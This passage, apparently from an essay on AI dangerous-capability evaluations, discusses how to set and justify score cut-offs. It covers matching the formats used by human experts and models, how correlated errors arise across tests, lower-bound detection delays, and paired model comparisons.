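A cut-off of 60% means little until the developer says how to score the test. Fixing the prompt, answer format and grader in advance prevents the developer from choosing a favourable version later, but it doesn't show that 60% is the right cut-off. To show that, the developer has to use exactly the same scoring method on models whose practical abilities are already known from more direct tests.

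Many cut-offs will be based on the scores of human experts, who should then take the test in the same format as the model. If experts choose from four options and the model has to write its answers, the comparison favours the experts. Matching the format corrects for guessing and question difficulty, but not for a model's trouble with unfamiliar wording. An expert who would have said "bathtub" can still recognise "whirlpool bath" as the answer. Answer-string scoring has no human equivalent, because nobody can directly measure the probability a person assigns to a phrase.

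### How much depends on one score

The best defence of current practice is that developers rely on several kinds of evidence, not on one likelihood score. A wording error is much less dangerous if the other tests can fail independently. If each of two tests misses a dangerous model 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 1% of the time. But the figure stays at 10% if both miss the same models for the same reason, such as weak elicitation. A second test also adds nothing if developers skip it after a low score on the first.

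Developers also test each new model, so a later test may correct an earlier mistake. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats test results as lower-bound estimates and considers how far they lag behind the real capability. If scores rose by 1 point a month, a score 2.7 points too low would delay a warning by less than three months. That delay may be tolerable if the developer can withdraw the model, but a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

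Comparing models, as Meta did with Code World Model, cancels any wording effect that they share. Miller shows that comparing them question by question also reduces sampling error. If two models score near 55% on the same 300 questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.1 points to 2.9. But wording effects are only partly shared. The English counterpart of the Spanish model gained about half as much from paraphrasing, so comparing the two would leave about half of the Spanish model's shift. And a comparison supports a safety decision only if the other model is known to be safe.

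Setting the cut-off low is the simplest protection. With a cut-off of 50%, the invented model would go on to further tests, and the 2.7 points would no longer matter. This would cause more false alarms, which seems acceptable when an alarm leads to another test. However, a low cut-off can only rule out weak models. Leading open-weight models already score more than twice as high as human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a cut-off at the experts' level would rule out none of them, however the evaluator worded the answers.
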